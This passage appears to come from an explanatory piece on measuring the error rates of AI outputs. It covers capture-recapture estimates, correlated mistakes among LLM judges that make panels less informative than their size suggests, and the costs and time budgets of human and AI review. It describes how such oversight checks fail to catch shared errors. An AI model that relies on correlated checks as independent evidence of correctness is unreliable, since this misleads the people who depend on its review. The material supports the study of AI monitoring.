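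Planted errors can replace one of the searches. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 60 real ones, their detection rate seems to be 80%, which would imply 75 real errors in total. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones, which Briand and colleagues report as a known problem in software testing.

A better remedy is to make one search a random sample of all the outputs, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) recommends for counting cases of disease. The outputs covered by this second search then can't depend on what the first search found. Suppose careful readers go through 1,000 random outputs and find 20 errors, 16 of which the check had flagged. The check's estimated detection rate is 80%, even if some errors are harder for it to detect than others. But with only 20 errors, the 95% interval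 runs from 56% to 94%, and the estimate leaves out errors that even careful readers can't see.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Two language models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, so their searches may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

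Shared errors make a panel of models much less informative than its size suggests. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The standard of truth was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. That can't easily explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only about two judges on a different kind of task too.

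Newer models still seem to have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose two checks each find 160 of 200 errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 8 errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 26, but the overlap formula would give an estimate of only about one remaining error. The correlation comes from a different task, so the numbers are only an illustration, but two similar checks can make a set of outputs look almost free of errors when it isn't.

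Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A second check that makes different mistakes is useful only if it is good enough to catch some of the errors the first one misses.

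### Setting the costs before the mix

An organisation can't choose a sensible division of work until it has put rough figures on three costs, in this order.

1. **A miss.** What does it cost when a wrong output reaches its user? Suppose it is $200.
2. **A false alarm.** What does it cost when a reviewer rejects a sound output? Suppose it is $50, and reviewers do this to 2% of the sound outputs they read.
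3. **Reading.** What does it cost to read one output? Suppose it is $5.

With these figures, the organisation can compare the cost of reading each group with the number of errors that reviewers would catch.

| Outputs | Cost of reading and false alarms | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 flagged | $3,740 | 120 | $31 |
| 9,350 unflagged | $56,060 | 30 | about $1,870 |

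If a miss costs $200, people should read the flagged outputs and leave most of the others. They should read everything only if a miss costs more than about $1,870, as it might if the outputs were drug doses. When a check ranks outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, reviewers can work down the list until the next output isn't worth reading. If a miss costs $200, they can stop when the next output's chance of being wrong falls below about 4%.

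Some errors do more harm than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of reading should also reflect how much harm an error would do and whether a reviewer could fix it. Ranking by these factors did about as well as ranking by the chance of error on one measure and better on another, but the second result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix. The general point is still sound, since a 2% chance of a wrong dose may deserve attention before a 50% chance of a misspelt name.

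Reviewers also have to decide how long to spend on each output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of revealing an error not yet found. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R, and missing it costs c, then checking pays only when the error rate is above

$$q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

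If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, the break-even error rate is 0.85%. In this model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate should spend about 12 minutes on each output when 10% are wrong, and about 4 minutes when 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of outputs still contain an undetected error. A better model therefore reduces checking time but not the rate of undetected errors, until it is good enough to need no checking. This exact result depends on the assumed search pattern and on each output containing at most one error.

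Stopping too early is the worse mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85% takes 352 outputs in a row without an error. The unflagged outputs in the running example have a true error rate of 0.43%, well below the limit, but would pass this test only about 22% of the time. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs written by another AI. When told that the writer made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it can't show how strongly people would react to the same false information.

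Reviewers should also read some unflagged outputs at random. This catches few errors, but it provides the only direct evidence about the errors that the check doesn't flag. If they use 100 of their 650 readings for this, they catch about 18 fewer errors in that batch. After ten such batches, they have a random sample of 1,000, which is enough to lower the upper limit to about 0.3% if they find no errors and neither the model nor its inputs have changed.
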